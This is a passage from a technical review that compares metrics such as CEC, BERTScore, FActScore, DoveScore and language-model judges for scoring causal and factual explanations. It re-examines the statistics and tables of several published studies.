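Planted errors show what a metric can miss, but its users also need to know how it behaves on text that models produce without an experimenter planting errors in it. Muhebwa and Osman tested CEC only on such text. None of the other studies below computed CEC, so the evidence on how it relates to human ratings or to facts comes from similar metrics, mainly BERTScore and the plain cosine similarity of embeddings.

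### What the students scored

Muhebwa and Osman's three student models were Phi-2, TinyLlama and Gemma-2B. Each student received the claim, the evidence and a label such as "supported" or "refuted", so it only had to justify that verdict. The researchers then scored each student's explanations against GPT-4's.

| Metric | Phi-2 | TinyLlama | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.247 | 0.200 | 0.104 |
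| ROUGE-1 | 0.556 | 0.518 | 0.356 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.312 | 0.253 | 0.130 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.385 | 0.338 | 0.221 |
| METEOR | 0.492 | 0.436 | 0.286 |
| BERTScore | 0.722 | 0.683 | 0.622 |
| CEC | 0.910 | 0.895 | 0.860 |

Every metric ranks the student models in the same order, with Phi-2 first. On this evidence, CEC is no more useful for choosing between them than BERTScore or a count of shared words.

Muhebwa and Osman rely on the levels of the scores instead. Gemma has a BLEU of only 0.104 but a CEC of 0.860, which they take as a sign that overlap metrics score small models too low. They would be right if Gemma made GPT-4's points in its own words, but an explanation that made different points about the same topic could also have a low BLEU and a fairly high CEC. Only reading Gemma's output would show which it did. They also suggest that BERTScore may score explanations that lack causal coherence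 too highly, although it gave all three students lower scores than CEC did.

It is hard to know whether 0.860 is high without a baseline. An obvious baseline would be the average score when each student explanation is compared with GPT-4's explanation of a different climate claim. If these mismatched pairs averaged 0.50, Gemma would have covered 72% of the distance from the baseline to a perfect match, but only 30% if they averaged 0.80.

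Muhebwa and Osman could have added two comparisons with little extra work. They could have scored the evidence sentences with no explanation added, since GPT-4's references largely restate the evidence. They could also have scored the students before training. They conclude that distillation improved the students' causal explanations, but they report results only for the trained versions.

### A t-test between two scales

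Muhebwa and Osman's main statistical argument for CEC is a comparison with BERTScore on 100 randomly chosen pairs of explanations. CEC averaged 0.908 (SD 0.017) and BERTScore averaged 0.720 (SD 0.047). CEC was higher for every pair, and the difference was highly significant in a paired t-test. They conclude that CEC is more sensitive to the quality of causal reasoning.

The test can't support that conclusion, because it only checks whether two averages differ. Suppose a new metric is the average of BERTScore and 1, so that 0.720 becomes 0.860. It would give higher scores than BERTScore on all 100 pairs and produce a *t* of about 60, yet it would rank the explanations exactly as BERTScore does.

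Even the direction of the difference may depend on a software setting. The documentation for the standard BERTScore program, *bert-score 0.3.13* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2023), gives an example in which the same texts score 0.959 raw and 0.759 after rescaling. This implies a baseline of about 0.83 for unrelated English sentences with the default model. Muhebwa and Osman don't report their settings, but their average BERTScore of 0.720 is below that baseline, so they probably either rescaled the scores or used a different underlying model. If they rescaled scores from the default model, the raw average was about 0.95, which is higher than CEC's 0.908, and the same t-test on the raw scores would have favoured BERTScore.

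The reported *t* of 100.34 is also inconsistent with the other figures. When two sets of scores have standard deviations of 0.047 and 0.017, the differences between them must have a standard deviation of at least 0.030. With 100 pairs and an average difference of 0.188, *t* can then be at most

$$\frac{0.188}{0.030/\sqrt{100}}\approx 63,$$

or about 65 after allowing for rounding. The averages clearly differ all the same, so the mistake changes little, but at least one of the published numbers is wrong.

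The data support a better argument for CEC, which the researchers don't make. Phi-2 leads Gemma by 0.050 on CEC (2.9 standard deviations) and by 0.100 on BERTScore (2.1 standard deviations). If those standard deviations hold for all three students, CEC separates the best student from the worst slightly more cleanly than BERTScore does. But Phi-2 might lead because its causal reasoning is better, or just because its phrasing is closer to GPT-4's.

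Human ratings could help decide between those two readings. In their list of contributions, Muhebwa and Osman claim that CEC correlates more consistently with human judgements of explanation quality than existing metrics do, but they report no human ratings and no such correlation.

### The sea-ice explanation

Muhebwa and Osman print only one pair of explanations, about the decline of sea ice at both poles. GPT-4 wrote that summer sea ice may disappear "during the 21st century". The student wrote that it may cease to exist "by the 21st century", which puts the predicted loss in the past. The student's text has five sentences and GPT-4's has four, so if the wrong preposition lowered the relevant cosines by 0.02, CEC would fall by less than 0.005.

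The endings differ more. GPT-4 closed by noting that Antarctic ice had grown until 2016, which limits the claim. The student began that sentence with the same words ("However, its important to note that") but then described a gap in our understanding of how fast the ice grows and shrinks in the two regions. No such gap appears in the printed summary of the evidence, and GPT-4 had compared the rates, writing that Antarctic ice later shrank faster than Arctic ice. The student also lists the growth of Antarctic ice as support for a claim of decline.

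Much of the resemblance between the two texts is in their framing. Both begin with "The claim that", continue with "The gradual increase", and later use "Furthermore" and "However". A student could learn these phrases from almost any of GPT-4's explanations, and sharing them probably raises the cosines whether or not the content matches.

Muhebwa and Osman write that the student preserved the causal structure of the teacher's explanation but simplified the regional contrasts and left out some of the timing. It is hard to find a causal structure in either text. Neither mentions warming or any other reason for the ice to decline, and GPT-4's "causal link" is only a trend.

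### The failures the researchers found

Muhebwa and Osman are frank about what went wrong in the students' output. The students often found the right evidence but skipped the steps between cause and effect, for instance by mentioning high levels of carbon dioxide without explaining how the gas warms the planet. They added irrelevant details and merged findings about particular regions or periods into broad statements. Sometimes they reversed cause and effect, as with warming and carbon dioxide emissions. (Warming does release some carbon dioxide, for example from thawing permafrost, so a checker would need to know which claim the explanation was about.)

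The researchers don't report how common these failures were or what CEC scores they received. They could have tested directly whether the failures lowered CEC by marking the explanations with reversed causes and comparing their scores with those of the others. The scores were so high and so tightly grouped that some of the faulty explanations probably scored around 0.90.

Besides the lack of fact-checking, they note that CEC is a single number, so it doesn't show which part of an explanation caused a low score. This is easy to fix in part, because the program already computes a best match for every sentence and could print them all. An evaluator would then see which sentences had no counterpart in the reference. The list would be less useful for finding a false sentence written in the reference's wording, because that sentence would have one of the best matches.

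### Scores against human ratings

By 2021, Clinciu and colleagues had already collected the kind of evidence missing from the CEC study, but for other metrics. They made an early attempt to find out which metrics agree with readers of explanations, though the explanations they studied were written by people, not models. They dropped the explanations on which the raters disagreed, which left 142. The table shows how well four metrics correlated with ratings of informativeness for each of the three diagrams. The last column gives the agreement among the raters, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance.

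| Diagram | BLEU-2 (pairs of words) | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | BLEURT | Agreement among raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burglar alarm | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| Wet grass | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Harvest and prices | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| All | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.38 |

Overall, the metrics based on embeddings did only slightly better than the overlap metrics. The correlation is 0.37 for BERTScore and 0.33 for BLEU-2, and with 142 explanations each has a margin of error of about 0.16. On the wet-grass diagram, BERTScore did worse than both overlap metrics in the table. Only 34 explanations of that diagram remained, and the raters hardly agreed about them, so even a good metric would have correlated poorly with their ratings.

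Two explanations of the harvest diagram show how automatic scores can differ from human ratings when the correlation between them is 0.37. One volunteer wrote that the cost depends on the harvest and on available subsidies, and that whether people buy the product depends on the cost. Raters gave this explanation 7 out of 7 for both informativeness and clarity. Another volunteer wrote "The harvest and subsidy contribute to the cost, cost then buys??" and received 2 for informativeness and 1.5 for clarity. BERTScore gave both explanations 0.20, while BLEURT gave the first 0.51 and the second 0.30.

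People's ratings of clarity and informativeness had a correlation of 0.82, so an explanation's clarity rating predicted its informativeness rating much better than any metric did.

#### Medical reports

*Evaluating Causal Explanation in Medical Reports with LLM-Based and Human-Aligned Metrics* (Cho and Choi, 2025) covers model-written diagnostic reports from teams in a shared competition, and its judges include language models. Some reports had to explain findings from chest X-rays, and others had to justify physicians' answers to multiple-choice questions. The task was to explain how the findings lead to the diagnosis, because a report that only lists a shadow on the lung is of limited use to a doctor.

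Cho and Choi compared six measures. Three are similarity metrics: BERTScore, BioSentVec (which uses embeddings trained on medical text), and the cosine similarity of general sentence embeddings. Two are prompts that give a GPT model both the generated report and a reference. "GPT-White" uses a rubric, which allots 30 of 100 points to the causal explanation in the X-ray task. "GPT-Black" adds points for sound causal reasoning and subtracts them for clinical or logical errors. The sixth is a review by people experienced in assessing clinical reports.

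They conclude that the GPT judges agree well with the experts and that the similarity metrics don't. Their X-ray results are evidence against the conclusion about the GPT judges.

| System | Experts | GPT-Black | GPT-White | Cosine | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.689 | 0.715 | 0.696 | 0.570 | 0.281 |
| B | 0.694 | 0.713 | 0.691 | 0.522 | 0.236 |
| C | 0.690 | 0.700 | 0.680 | 0.541 | 0.256 |
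| D | 0.682 | 0.696 | 0.683 | 0.538 | 0.259 |
| E | 0.694 | 0.689 | 0.633 | 0.571 | 0.179 |

The experts ranked system E joint first, while both GPT judges ranked it last. Spearman's correlation with the experts' ranking is −0.15 for GPT-Black, −0.36 for GPT-White and −0.87 for BERTScore. Cosine similarity has the only positive correlation in the table, at 0.10. These figures are weak evidence because there are only five systems and the experts' scores span just 0.012.

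Of the three systems in the multiple-choice task, the experts preferred A, followed by C and then B, with C and B almost level. Cosine similarity and BioSentVec gave the same order, while the two GPT judges swapped C and B. BERTScore was the only metric that clearly disagreed with the experts, because it ranked A last.

Cho and Choi also praise GPT-Black for its discriminative power, meaning the gap between its scores for the best and worst systems. Its gap is the widest in the multiple-choice task, at 0.136, but in the X-ray task it is 0.026, compared with 0.102 for BERTScore. A metric that assigned random numbers could also have a very wide gap, so a wide gap is useful only if the right systems are at the top.

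They acknowledge that they had few expert reviewers and didn't measure how much the reviewers agreed. The figures are also averages over whole systems. A hospital needs to know which reports contain mistakes, and a metric could rank five systems perfectly without being able to identify those reports.

### Correct answers that don't resemble the reference

*CommonWhy* (Toroghi, Moradi Kalarde and Sanner, 2026) contains 15,000 "why" questions about people, places and events in Wikidata, a public database. Many of the questions have several right answers. One asks why An Chang-ok couldn't have voted for Choi Kyu-hah to become president of South Korea. It has three right answers: An is not a South Korean citizen; An was born in 2003, after Choi took office in 1979; and Choi did not become president through a public election. Each reason is sufficient, but they have little in common, so a metric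 that used only one as its reference would score the other two too low. Toroghi and colleagues therefore compared each answer with every reference listed for its question and kept the highest score.

They measured correctness separately by having GPT-4o judge whether each answer was logically equivalent to at least one reference. The table shows the results for five language models on the half of the questions that covers less well-known subjects. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the absolute numbers are out of date, but only the relation between the columns matters here.

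| Model | BERTScore precision | BERTScore recall | BERTScore F1 | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 0.172 | 0.412 | 0.289 | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.072 | 0.424 | 0.242 | 57.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.277 | 0.476 | 0.375 | 43.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.032 | 0.394 | 0.207 | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.214 | 0.435 | 0.323 | 39.2% |

Gemini's answers were the most similar to the references and also came first on BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR, but o3's answers were correct more often, by 24 percentage points. Spearman's correlation between the F1 scores and correctness is −0.10 for these five models. Adding two systems that combine a language model with the database raises it to 0.32, largely because one of them, KB-Binder, was last on both measures, with 18.5% of its answers correct and an F1 of 0.042. The similarity scores were useful for identifying a system that hardly worked,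 but not for ranking the others.

Toroghi and colleagues take the mismatch as evidence that similarity to a reference doesn't necessarily reflect correct causal reasoning. Answer length may explain part of the mismatch. Recall is nearly the same for all five models, between 0.39 and 0.48, while precision varies from 0.03 to 0.28. This would happen if every model's answer contained something close to the reference but some models added much more text. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 probably wrote longer answers than Gemini, with extra sentences that had no counterpart in a short reference.

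This uncertainty comes with any observational comparison, in which researchers take texts as they find them instead of editing them. The models' answers differ in length, style, detail and correctness at once. The comparison can show that similarity is a poor guide to correctness for the answers people actually get, which no planted-error test can do. To find out how much of the problem is due to length, researchers would have to shorten GPT-5.1's answers without changing their content and score them again.

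One part of the study is closer to a controlled experiment, because Toroghi and colleagues built the questions about well-known and less well-known subjects from the same general rules, such as that people can't vote in an election held before they were born. The reasoning is the same in both halves, and mainly the fame of the subjects differs. All five language models answered more questions correctly in the well-known half, by 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points, but BERTScore fell slightly for four of them. For example, GPT-5.1's accuracy rose from 57.1% to 60.5% while its BERTScore F1 fell from 0.242 to 0.239. Differences in style between models can't explain this, because each model is compared with itself.

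The measure of correctness depends on GPT-4o's judgement, and an answer that gives a real cause missing from the list counts as wrong. Two annotators searched the relevant database entries for further causes to make the lists as complete as possible, but they kept only those that both found.

A correct answer could also contain false statements. Toroghi and colleagues took the answers that GPT-4o had judged correct and computed each one's FActScore, the share of its atomic claims that Wikidata or Wikipedia supports. The scores were modest for all the models and lower for less well-known subjects. A model might correctly answer that An was born too late to vote but get the year of birth wrong. The wrong answers have no FActScore, so we can't tell from these results whether factual errors were more common in answers that resembled the references.

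### Recommendations and the customers they describe

The largest gap between similarity and accuracy appears in Kabongo and Guigue's study of systems that explain product recommendations. They used Amazon reviews of toys, clothes, beauty products, sports equipment and mobile phones to test six recommenders on about 164,000 customer-product pairs. NRT and Att2Seq are recurrent networks from 2017. PETER, CER and PEPLER use transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, and XRec builds on the language model Llama 2.

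To make each reference, a small Llama 3 model extracted every opinion about the product from the customer's review, along with its topic and whether it was positive, negative or neutral. In one example, a customer who bought a sweater as a gift thought the material felt cheap, but liked the design and found the sweater true to size. The model discarded the remarks about the gift and the brand. A fixed rule then assembled the rest into a paragraph, which begins "The user would appreciate this product because it has a really cute design" and then mentions the cheap material.

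Kabongo and Guigue also split each recommender's explanations into statements and had a second Llama model judge which of these the full reference supported. Precision, the share of supported statements, ranged from 4.38%, for NRT on toys, to 32.88%, for XRec on sports equipment. Recall, the share of reference statements that the explanation supported, ranged from 0.27% to 29.86%. But the recommenders' BERTScores were between 0.81 and 0.90, which Kabongo and Guigue describe as very high.

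#### Whether 0.90 is a high BERTScore

That description depends on whether they rescaled the scores. Neither their paper nor Kabongo and Guigue's guide to their code specifies this, and the guide only lists BERTScore among the metrics. According to the developers' note on rescaling BERTScore, raw scores from the large RoBERTa model, the default for English, often fall between 0.85 and 0.95.

The scores are almost certainly raw. If they were already rescaled, the raw values would be between 0.97 and 0.98, and the same BERTScore note gives a raw average of only 0.93 for a set of German-to-English machine translations. The recommenders would then have matched their references more closely than the translation programs matched human translations, which is very unlikely because the recommenders missed at least 70% of the statements in their references.

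Rescaling with the default model's baseline of 0.83 turns the range from 0.81 to 0.90 into −0.13 to 0.41. The bottom of the range is no better than the score for two random sentences. The scores in the study by Toroghi and colleagues look much lower, but they were evidently rescaled, and without rescaling they would lie between about 0.84 and 0.89. The two studies therefore found roughly the same degree of similarity and reported it on different scales.

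So the contrast between 0.90 and 33% comes mostly from the difference in units. It doesn't show that BERTScore gives bad explanations good scores, because on a sensible scale their scores weren't good. But a developer who sees 0.90 on a scale that seems to run from 0 to 1 may well think the system is nearly finished.

The rankings are better evidence because they don't depend on the scale. XRec had the highest precision in four of the five categories but was among the lowest on the similarity metrics. Anyone choosing by similarity would have rejected the recommender that the Llama judge rated most accurate. But Att2Seq had the best similarity scores overall and was first or second for precision in every category, so similarity wasn't always misleading.

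#### Two checks that disagree

Kabongo and Guigue also computed precision with StEnt, their entailment metric that compares statements in pairs. Both methods produced low scores, but for mobile phones they ranked the six recommenders in almost exactly opposite orders.

| Recommender | Precision (Llama judge) | Precision (entailment model) | Recall (Llama judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XRec | 32.3% | 10.4% | 29.0% |
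| Att2Seq | 28.2% | 11.0% | 23.9% |
| CER | 26.0% | 18.8% | 15.3% |
| PETER | 22.4% | 16.2% | 14.1% |
| PEPLER | 21.5% | 22.4% | 15.6% |
| NRT | 11.1% | 24.8% | 0.4% |

Spearman's correlation between the two precision columns is −0.94. XRec also scores poorly on the entailment measure in the other categories, ranking last in three and second to last in toys. The case against similarity metrics depends heavily on XRec's ranking, but the entailment measure supports the ranking those metrics gave it.

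Kabongo and Guigue's explanation for NRT is that a recommender that makes only a few statements can get high precision if those statements are common. A remark like "it works well", for example, would fit a large share of phone reviews. NRT's near-zero recall supports this explanation. If XRec's statements often combine several opinions, its low score may come from the weakness of comparing statements in pairs.

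The researchers consider the Llama judge more reliable because it has the full context and its results are more stable. That is plausible, but stable results can still be inaccurate. The judge also belongs to the same family of models as XRec, so it might favour XRec's style. Kabongo and Guigue regularly checked the extraction of statements by hand, but they don't report comparing either precision measure with human judgements, which would be needed to decide between the two columns.

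#### Agreement with a customer

In the slides for their conference talk, Kabongo and Guigue call a text factually consistent with a reference if the reference contains all of the text's information and nothing in the text contradicts the reference. The reference here is a customer's opinion, so factual consistency means agreement with that opinion.

A statement can therefore fail the test and still be true, so a precision of 33% doesn't mean that two-thirds of the statements were false. If a recommender wrote that the sweater was warm, the statement would count as unsupported because the customer didn't mention warmth. A statement that the material felt luxurious would contradict this customer but perhaps not the next one, and no fact about the sweater would show which customer was right. Kabongo and Guigue call the unsupported statements hallucinations, which is fair for a system that is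 supposed to predict what a particular customer will like.

XRec may also often contradict the customers. StCoh, the version that penalises contradiction, gave XRec a negative average precision in four of the five categories. StCoh keeps only the best match for each statement, so for some of XRec's statements the entailment model must have rated even the best match as more contradictory than supportive. Alternatively, the model may mistake opinions about different features, such as a pretty colour and a poor fit, for contradictions.

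The highest precision a recommender could reach is also unclear, because it has to guess what a customer will think before the customer has written anything. Scoring a second customer's review of the same product against the first customer's reference would give a useful estimate of that limit. If two owners of the same phone agree on only 35% of their statements, XRec's 32% is about as good as could be expected, but if they agree on 80%, it is poor.

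## Checking the claims: fact-checking metrics and language-model judges

An alignment metric compares an explanation with a reference and relies on the reference's writer to have got the facts right. A fact-checking metric instead splits the explanation into claims and looks for evidence for each one, for example in Wikipedia. A language-model judge can in principle do this fact-checking and also compare the explanation with a reference, all with one prompt.

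### FActScore

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced the best-known metric of this kind and tested it on biographies. Marking whole sentences right or wrong would have been too coarse. ChatGPT put 4.4 facts into an average sentence, and 40% of its sentences mixed facts that Wikipedia supports with facts that it doesn't. The procedure therefore works on smaller units:

1. Split the text into atomic claims, each stating a single fact.
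2. For each claim, retrieve relevant passages from a trusted source.
3. Decide whether the passages support the claim.
4. Report the share of claims that they support.

If *A* is the set of claims in a text and *C* is the source, then

$$\text{FActScore}=\frac{\text{number of claims in }A\text{ that }C\text{ supports}}{|A|}.$$

The formula assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. These assumptions hold fairly well for biographies and Wikipedia, but less well for causal explanations, because people dispute causes and some links matter far more than others.

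Min and colleagues first had human annotators check the claims in biographies that three systems of the time had written about 183 people. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. Two annotators labelling the same claims agreed on 88% to 96% of them, depending on the system.

Checking by hand cost about $4 per biography, so the researchers also built an automatic version. They report an error rate below 2%, measured as the gap between the automatic and human scores for a whole system, using the best automatic variant for each system. Mistakes on individual claims can cancel out in this measure. For example, judging each claim by coin flip would give InstructGPT a score of 50%, only 7.5 points from the human figure, even though the individual judgments would be random.

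Without retrieved passages to read, ChatGPT accepted so many unsupported claims that it overestimated InstructGPT's score by 39.6 points. Providing the passages reduced the overestimate to 5.1 points.

### Newer checkers and their agreement with people

*OpenFActScore* (2025) is an open-source version of the same procedure. Other successors let the checker decide when to search. In *EAVer* (2026), a single agent splits a response into claims, rates its confidence in each, and groups them by subject. It searches only if a group contains a claim with medium or low confidence. This saves searches, but a mistake the agent is confident about, such as the claim that melting sea ice raises the sea level, can go unchecked.

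The most widely used test of the verification step is LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of 29,320 claims from 11 datasets. Each claim comes with a document and a human label for whether the document supports it. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) describes a checker that asks up to three different models questions about each claim and counts a contradiction only when two of them agree. Its average balanced accuracy was 79.5%, matching the best single model on the leaderboard. Hobbs and Hinson sell the checker, but they released its predictions so others can recompute the score.

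| Dataset | Supported claims kept | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| REVEAL (steps of reasoning) | 96.0% | 85.3% | 90.6% |
| AggreFact-CNN (news summaries) | 95.0% | 57.9% | 76.5% |
| ExpertQA (answers to experts' questions) | 60.5% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Average of all 11 | 81.9% | 77.2% | 79.5% |

These rates are good enough to compare systems, but the result for a single explanation is very noisy. If an explanation has nine supported claims and one unsupported claim, a checker with the average rates has a 77% chance of catching the unsupported one. If its errors are independent, it also has an 83% chance of wrongly flagging at least one of the supported claims. On ExpertQA, which is probably the closest of the three to free-form explanation, all the leading systems scored about 60%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

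Agreement also depends heavily on the task. *CAAFC* (2026) reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.946 between language models and the human majority on true-or-false claims, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. That figure covers only claims on which the models were unanimous, which probably leaves out the hard cases. *Peerify* (2026) tests claims from peer reviews, many of which are only partly supported. No checker scored above 0.38 out of 1 on its 300 hand-labelled claims.

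Two checkers can differ widely on how much of the same text is supported. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of Reddit's AI search, used both MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact-checking, and a language-model judge to check the same 2,000 claims. MiniCheck flagged 28.8% as unsupported and the judge flagged 11.0%. Only 8.7% of the claims failed both checks.

Automated checkers and people disagree partly because human judgments can be unreliable. In *NewsBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI news reporting, experts who verified claims often disagreed with each other (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.39). Senior fact-checkers then reviewed over 200 claims that an AI judge had called false and the experts had called true. They found that in 60% of these cases, the judge was right or the claim was ambiguous. One such claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired,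 when some remained.

### The polar bear explanations, claim by claim

The reversed polar bear explanation, in which hungry bears melt the ice, splits into six claims:

- Polar bears hunt seals from sea ice.
- The ice melts earlier in the year.
- Some populations of bears have less time to hunt.
- These populations go longer without food.
- Fewer cubs survive.
- These populations shrink.

A good source supports all six claims, so this false explanation gets a perfect score. The split removed the word "when", which expressed the false causal link.

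The flood story also gives six claims. Even "the sea rises" is true, although for reasons other than floating ice. Only the claim about flooded dens fails, so the story scores 5/6, or 0.83. The true paraphrase scores 1.00, compared with 0.20 on ROUGE-1, because the checker compares each claim with evidence, whatever its wording.

A checker can also extract causal links and test them as claims. For the reversal, the extra claims are that hunger makes the ice melt earlier, that hunger leaves fewer cubs alive, and that fewer cubs make the population shrink. The flood story has four links, and only the last is sound.

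| Explanation | Events supported | Links supported | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase (true) | 6 of 6 | 3 of 3 | 1.00 |
| Reversal (false) | 6 of 6 | 2 of 3 | 0.89 |
| Flood story (false) | 5 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0.60 |

Now the true explanation ranks first, but the reversal still scores 0.89 because the false link is only one of its nine claims. Listing the links separately makes the problem much easier to see.

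Checking a causal link requires evidence for the link itself, not just for the two events. The fact-checking prompt in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) includes the rule "Related premises alone are not sufficient evidence." Under that rule, one article about early melting and another about hungry bears would only partly support the claim that early melting causes the bears' hunger. The University of Toronto's account would fully support the claim because it describes the mechanism.

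The benchmark scores are weak evidence of how well checkers do this. GauntletScore has a component for causal claims, but Hobbs and Hinson switched it off for LLM-AggreFact, so its 79.5% score there doesn't measure that component.

### True statements in a false order

*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a benchmark that tests for this weakness. In its opening example, Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and Amy later goes out with John. The false version keeps each statement true but mentions the outing first, so that it seems to have provoked the violence.

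The benchmark starts from 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o-mini broke each summary into events, and a program shuffled them. The model then wrote a new story one event at a time, treating each as the next logical development. Every summary has four false versions, which differ in their shuffle degree:

$$\text{shuffle degree}=\frac{\text{pairs of events in the wrong order}}{\text{all pairs of events}}.$$

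If we leave out the background fact that polar bears hunt seals from sea ice, the reversed polar bear explanation has five events, which form ten pairs. Melting should come before the shorter hunting time and the hunger but comes after both, so two pairs are in the wrong order and the shuffle degree is 0.20. In MontageLie, the shuffle degree ranges from 0.80–0.90 for the easiest lies to 0.05–0.15 for the hardest. Annotators checked 200 lies and found that the meaning had changed in at least 96% of them at every difficulty level, while the events were almost always intact.

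The scores below show how often, in percent, an evaluator would rate a random true text above a random false one. Guessing gets 50.

| Evaluator | Easiest lies | Hardest lies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 53.9 | 54.4 | 54.1 |
| AlignScore (checks each sentence) | 56.5 | 56.3 | 56.6 |
| FActScore with GPT-4o-mini | 50.9 | 49.7 | 50.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B as judge | 61.1 | 54.4 | 58.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 68.8 | 58.6 | 64.2 |
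| DoveScore with GPT-4o-mini | 69.1 | 57.9 | 65.3 |

FActScore did no better than guessing. The same model did 14 points better when it judged whole texts, which suggests that splitting the text removed information the model could have used.

DoveScore is Zheng and colleagues' own remedy. It separates events from descriptive facts, whose order doesn't matter, and checks both against the source. It then multiplies the share of supported events by an order score, which is 1 minus the shuffle degree:

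$$\text{DoveScore}=\alpha\,S_{\text{events}}\,S_{\text{order}}+(1-\alpha)\,S_{\text{descriptive}},$$

where α is the share of claims that are events. For the reversal, α is 5/6, the order score is 0.80, and the source supports every claim, so DoveScore is 5/6 × 0.80 + 1/6, or 0.83. That is an improvement on FActScore's 1.00, but hardly a warning.

Checking the order of events is also only a partial substitute for checking what caused them. If tourist ships reach the Arctic in summer and fewer cubs survive the following winter, DoveScore would accept an explanation that the ships caused the decline, because the events are in the right order.

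The models in this test are weak by current standards, and a newer judge that read the whole text would probably do much better. A newer model inside FActScore would help much less, because FActScore reduces the text to a list of events, and the error is in the links between them. FActScore would have to extract those links before a newer model could check them.

### Padding, missing evidence and bad splits

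Adding obvious truths can raise an explanation's score. If the flood story also included ten trivial truths, such as that polar bears are mammals, 15 of its 16 claims would pass and its score would rise from 0.83 to 0.94. Omissions don't lower the score. Min and colleagues give the example of a short, accurate biography of Mary I of England. It says that she lost the right to succeed to the throne but doesn't explain how she regained it and became queen, the causal step a reader would most want.

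A claim can fail because it is false or because the checker found nothing about it. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims. For 23% of them, the problem was usually that Wikipedia didn't mention something it should have mentioned if it were true. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) let annotators in a human audit answer that they couldn't tell from the evidence, but counted those answers as unsupported because automatic checkers do the same. A correct but obscure cause would therefore lower the score as much as an invented one.

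Finding the right evidence is difficult. Wan, Hirsch and colleagues (2025), in *GenerationPrograms*, tested methods for recovering the source sentences that people had marked as the basis for an answer. On a scale from 0 to 100, matching by semantic similarity had an F1 of 0.1, and prompting a language model had 7.8. Their method, which reconstructs how the answer could have been assembled from its sources, reached 47.4. The test is strict, since an unmarked sentence might support the answer equally well. Still, a fact-checker that retrieves evidence by comparing embeddings may miss much of the evidence it needs.

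The evidence can also be out of date. Antarctic sea ice grew until 2016, so a checker that retrieved an article from 2015 might reject the claim that ice is declining at both poles. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tests whether judges notice outdated documents. The researchers give a judge credit only if it flags a document for the right reason, because a judge can easily flag one for the wrong reason.

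Splitting can introduce errors. The polar bear reference says that "some populations" shrink. If the splitter shortens this to "polar bear populations shrink", it turns a true claim into a doubtful one, since the bears in Svalbard have stayed in good condition. The score also depends on how many claims the splitter produces. Dividing the opening sentence of the flood story into "polar bears hunt seals" and "polar bears hunt from sea ice" raises the story's score from 5/6 to 6/7 without changing the text.

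### The case for using a judge instead

A capable language-model judge could avoid most of these problems. It can read the whole explanation, so it may detect that a cause and its effect have been swapped. It can ignore padding, accept a paraphrase, and recognise a correct cause missing from the reference. If it also has search results, a separate fact-checker may seem redundant.

*GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, uses judges for this reason. Two sound legal analyses can differ so much in wording that similarity to a model solution can't show whether an essay found the right issues. Other studies report high agreement with people:

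- In *L2-Bench* (2026), which covers language teaching, the best judge had access to reference answers and matched human verdicts 91.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.746.
- In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge agreed with human raters on 88.3% of answers to legal questions. It passed only about 3% of the answers that the raters considered wrong, but it rejected 15% of those they considered right.

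In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) compared judges with similarity metrics. Each method had to pick the correct response from a pair in which only one was correct. With a human-written reference, even the worst judge did better than every alternative, including the cosine similarity between each response and the same reference. This is strong evidence that a judge with a good reference can replace an alignment metric where correctness matters. Without a reference, some judges did no better than the simple metrics.

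### Correct, wrong and missing references

Krumdick and colleagues had finance professionals write 160 difficult questions with full answers, and added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an existing benchmark. GPT-4 had written the MT-Bench reference answers, and the researchers found that 15 of the 40 were wrong or used invalid reasoning.

Six language models then answered all 200 questions, and three people graded each of the 1,200 responses. Five of the models also served as judges. The table shows the kappa between three of these judges and the human graders when each judge graded one response at a time. It separates the questions the judge could answer correctly itself from those it couldn't.

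| Judge | Could it answer the question? | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | Yes | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Phi-4 | No | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

When a judge couldn't answer a question, its unaided grades were only slightly better than chance. Having it answer first didn't reliably help, because it then compared the response with its own wrong answer. Giving it a correct reference restored most of the agreement.

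The researchers also tried references that people had edited to be wrong, and references taken from other questions. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the average kappa across the five judges was:

| Reference | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Human-written, correct | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o, checked by people | 0.61 |
| From an unrelated question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Human-written, then edited to be wrong | 0.21 |

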